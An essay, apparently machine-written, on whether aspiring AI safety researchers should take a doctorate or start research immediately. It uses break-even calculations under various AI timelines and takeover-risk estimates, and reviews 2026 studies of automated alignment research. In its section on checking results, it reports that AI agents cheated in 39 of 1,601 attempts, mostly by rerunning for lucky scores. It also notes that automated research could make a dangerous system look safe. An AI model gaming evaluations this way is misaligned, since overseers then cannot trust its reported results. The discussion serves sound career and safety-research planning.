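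Nobody knows T, but averaging over several possible values is easy. If 4 and 20 years are equally likely, starting now yields an average of 12, while training first yields either 0 or 30, an average of 15. If 3 and 10 years are equally likely, starting now averages 6.5 and training first averages 5.

Training comes out ahead in the first comparison, even though it has a 50% chance of producing nothing, because it gains much more if there is plenty of time than it loses if time is short. If the student knew she had exactly 12 years, training would be ahead by 2 units instead of 3. Uncertainty about the date therefore favors training slightly.

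### Relaxing the assumptions

Doctoral students also produce research. An adviser at the careers organization 80,000 Hours argued in early 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, that a doctorate is more like an entry-level research job than like more years of school. If a student produces r units a year during five years of training and m units a year afterwards, the break-even point is

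T = 5 × (m − r) / (m − 1)

| Yearly output after training (m) | Break-even if students produce nothing | Break-even if students produce half a unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 6.25 years |

If students produce half a unit of research a year during training, training also gives a higher expected output than specializing at once when the time left is equally likely to be 3 or 10 years, at 7 units against 6.5. But this only applies if the student's research is about alignment. A thesis in pure mathematics may contribute almost nothing to alignment, however good it is.

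People who start at once also improve with practice. If their output rises by half after five years of work, they average 7.75 in the same comparison and are ahead again. The choice therefore depends largely on how much more someone learns from a doctorate than from five years on the job, which nobody has measured in alignment. Shorter training can be worthwhile even if it raises output less. Two years of training that raise output by half break even six years from the start, and the NIH's two or three years of training seem to have raised doctors' output by at least that much.

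Early work may also be worth more than later work. One reader of the adviser's post estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10% to 20% when the danger arrived, so a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years.

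Valuing earlier work more highly can easily reverse the result. If each year's work is worth 10% more than the next year's, starting now wins the 4-or-20 comparison by 6.4 to 5.2. The two routes tie when the difference is a little over 5% a year. The adviser replied that people working just before advanced AI arrives will know much better what it looks like. A research lead may also become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction, which fits the shortage of agenda-setters that employers reported to MATS.

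A beginner who starts at once may choose a bad topic. If she has an even chance of wasting two years on one that training would have helped her avoid, she loses a year on average, which lowers the break-even point from ten years to nine. The change is small, and doctoral students choose bad topics too.

### The case for a doctorate

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, alignment researcher Adam Gleave and his coauthors Ortega and McGowan recommend a PhD to people who want to become research leads, which they say typically takes about five years. They don't recommend it for most other roles. Someone who mainly wants to run experiments well will learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

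Much of the argument is about mentors. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often judge at once how promising it is. A student who proposes an idea every week would get about 250 judgments in five years, while someone who has to test every idea alone would get ten results. Independent researchers usually have no such mentor, and junior staff at companies and nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas. But a supervisor's judgment is only a prediction, and it may often be wrong in a field without settled methods.

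Gleave and colleagues consider a doctorate unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away. In the simple calculation, ten years is only the break-even point, so their conclusion holds only if training more than doubles a researcher's output or students do useful work during it.

One critic replied that many doctorates teach bad methods, reward writing that obscures, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who do this. But he argued that even an ordinary program trains students to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs and report confidence intervals. He often found these practices missing from safety research by people with neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. He conceded that selection at admission may explain much of how well doctoral students turn out.

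Another reader, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought students spent less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programs. That would be under three weeks in five years. The estimate seems too low for students who have a good weekly meeting with a supervisor, but plausible for those who mostly work through a supervisor's list of experiments.

People in this dispute often mean different things by "doctorate". Several replies defend only a doctorate on an alignment problem, which is a form of early specialization. Gleave has no objection to starting on unrelated projects, but admits that an ordinary doctorate does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. The argument about mentors therefore supports long training under a good supervisor, but gives little support to completing a doctorate in physics or mathematics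 first.

### Reasons for leaving or never starting

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a German doctorate in technical AI safety. The writer thinks most academic papers have no practical effect, partly because academics are too far from the leading companies to know which problems are urgent. Universities also lack computing power and access to unpublished models. Students often work alone for months or years before seeing results, which is bad for their mental health, and the degree can take three to seven years.

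Gleave praised doctorates for the fast feedback that this writer found missing. Both could be right, because feedback depends on how much time the supervisor has and how well they know the student's topic. The writer also accepts Gleave's main point that people learn to judge ideas by having the freedom to try their own and watch them fail. One commenter replied that a doctorate is the easiest way for someone without one to get paid for research, and that students can attend fellowships while enrolled.

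Some people who replied to Gleave gave more personal reasons, such as low pay and depression. They also pointed out that the best programs are so competitive that a student may have to spend her whole undergraduate degree preparing to get in.

Students can also leave a PhD partway through. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people apply even if they are unsure, because an application takes a few days to a few weeks, costs around $80 per university, and doesn't commit them to finishing the degree.

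Being able to leave a doctorate early improves a student's average in this calculation. Suppose again that 4 and 20 years are equally likely, and that she learns which it is after one year of training. If it is 4, she quits and works for the remaining three, which raises her average from 15 to 16.5. But she would also average 16.5 if she worked for the first year and then decided whether to train. Since universities take almost a year to admit students, she could apply while she works and lose little by waiting. This assumes that she will find out in time, which is doubtful. As the adviser at 80,000 Hours pointed out, if her estimate changes because the AI has already arrived, it is too late to switch.

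### Personal fit and choosing which years to aim at

The adviser thought that how well a doctorate suits the person matters more than timelines. One argument for this used forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction site, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The forecasts gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, already existed, and a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, six years later. If work after AGI is useless, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value. A doctorate that made someone a little more than twice as effective would therefore be worth the delay, and fit can easily make that much difference.

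The 45% is the share of futures in which the researcher has any time left. Those are the longer futures, so she may keep more than 45% of her expected working years. If she is equally likely to have 4 or 20 years, a five-year delay leaves her time in only half of the cases but keeps 15 of the 24 years across both cases. On the other hand, the forecasts are nearly four years old, and January 2029 is now about two years away.

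One reader objected that if estimates of the time left have shortened, fewer people should do doctorates. This is compatible with the adviser's view of individual choices. The less time is left, the better a doctorate must suit someone to be worth doing, but it may still be worthwhile for people who are exceptionally well suited to it.

Others suggest that newcomers prepare for the years in which their work would matter most. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes that a newcomer estimate how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much good each plan would do if AGI came then. She then multiplies each estimate of good by the probability of its date and follows the plan with the highest result. If she gives the dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and expects the plans to do 1, 5 and 6 units of good, the results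 are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2, so she should prepare for 2032 even though she thinks 2027 is more likely.

The exercise rightly allows for beginners who could do little in a very short time. But it counts what each plan would achieve only if AGI arrives on that plan's target date, even though starting now would also do some good if AGI came in 2032. A better method would add up what each plan would achieve across all the dates. One commenter also thought people overestimate how long they need to prepare, since a few had made useful contributions in their first year. Those few generally had backgrounds in machine learning or AI, however.

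Some people would give extra weight to short timelines because fewer others will have had time to help. A reader of the adviser's post suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, perhaps 70% of effort should go to the short ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives reasons to doubt this. If companies automate AI research very soon, the safety community probably won't be able to put most of its money to good use by then, and will have little time to use AI systems that are still under control. Short timelines may be neglected because it is hard to do much about them.

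### Christiano's warning

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He also saw meaningful risks within six to twelve months. In an interview the following week with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

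These numbers have very different implications for training. If useful human research has the same chance, h, of ending each year, a researcher who starts five years later can expect to do (1 − h)⁵ times as much work.

| Yearly chance that useful work ends | Share left after a five-year delay | How much training must multiply output |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (an even chance within ten years) | 71% | 1.4 times |
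| 10% | 59% | 1.7 times |
| 33% | 13% | 7.6 times |

Five years of training that doubles a researcher's output is worthwhile only if the yearly chance that human research stops being useful is below about 13%. If research stays useful until an AI takeover, and the yearly risk of takeover is 10%, the training is still worthwhile. If research stops being useful when superintelligence arrives, and the yearly chance of that is one in three, hardly any training could justify the delay. Christiano hopes, according to Patel's summary, that AI systems will themselves work out how to control superintelligence. The human research that matters would then be the work done before they do so, which is closer to the one-in-three case.

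Christiano gave both figures for the next year only, and a chance of one in three may not recur every year. Using it for every year also assumes that nobody slows down, but he was arguing that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. He thought fixing the security would take at least months, and admitted that few people shared his view. A student who finds him half convincing should probably use a mixture of these rates, and most of the years she expects to have will then come from the futures with low rates.

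The table is also relevant to an objection to Gleave. One reader correctly pointed out that AI arriving *within* ten years, unlike AI arriving *in* ten years, could come next year, and concluded that many people should start research as soon as possible. But if there is a 50% chance of AI arriving within ten years and the risk is spread evenly, training is worthwhile if it raises output by more than about 41%.

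### What AI agents could do by late 2026

AI may take over parts of research long before it takes over all of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

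For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours for the task. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

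The agents had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So for faults that a benchmark can measure, experienced people added little even at the start. This weakens the case for training mainly to improve scores quickly, whether through broad study or early specialization.

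Choosing between research proposals seems harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every other model did no better than chance.

The human judgments were not very reliable either. Before discussion, the ten raters agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues let the raters discuss the proposals in pairs and kept only strongly held judgments, and to 77% when they also required a large gap in scores. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the raters had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion. The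 benchmark also measures agreement between researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

Judgment about experiments is already less safe from automation. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts chose experiments and interpreted the results for fixed research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model matched the best expert's score using less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

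Researchers' remaining advantage over AI may be in choosing the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, models matched research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That test scores proposals by how closely they resemble what researchers published the following year, so a good idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

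### Which skills keep their value longest

In April, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews advised his doctoral students on this in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (Andrews, 2026). He considers three cases. If models become better than people at every intellectual task, no training will be worthwhile, so he tells students who still want to finish their degrees to ignore that case. If models level off near their current ability, which he finds implausible, students will need to use them well. If models become excellent at coding, writing and proofs but stay weak at judgment, choosing good problems will become more valuable.

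Students who have already decided to continue can reasonably ignore the first case. Someone still choosing between the routes can't, because starting now has its greatest advantage over training in that case. The boundary is also moving quickly. Andrews thought in April that models lacked taste and judgment, and by October Sherburn had found one that outperformed experts at the experimental part. A doctorate that starts in autumn 2027 would end around 2032.

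Checking results is likely to remain valuable at least as long as people have to decide whether to trust AI research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. People already have trouble checking automated research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. In the August study, 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by repeating a run in the hope of a lucky score.

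Foundational training has an advantage here. Researchers catch a lucky score through the habits Gleave listed, such as repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals, and a student can learn these in any good statistics-heavy discipline. She probably doesn't need five years to learn them, though learning to spot a subtle error in a proof may take much longer.

Deciding what to measure is a different skill. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects people to keep choosing which scores are worth improving, working out what could go wrong, and interpreting surprising results. All three tasks require a view of what makes an AI system dangerous, which a student is more likely to develop by working on alignment than by finishing a physics thesis. A fellowship lets her start that work quickly but usually ends after a few months, whereas a doctorate or job in alignment can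 give her the same mentor for years.

AI agents could speed up learning under both broad training and early specialization. If an agent can test an idea in an afternoon, a beginner may see more of her ideas fail in one year than earlier students did in five. She would get some of the quick feedback that made early specialization less risky in computing, provided she can tell a real result from a misleading one.

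The TASTE method could help show which training improves judgment. Baig and colleagues' ten raters, who had between six months and four years of safety experience, were too few to compare by background. A larger group could judge proposals that other teams then carry out. Researchers could then compare how well people with doctorates in other fields, doctorates in alignment, and no doctorate predicted which proposals would succeed.
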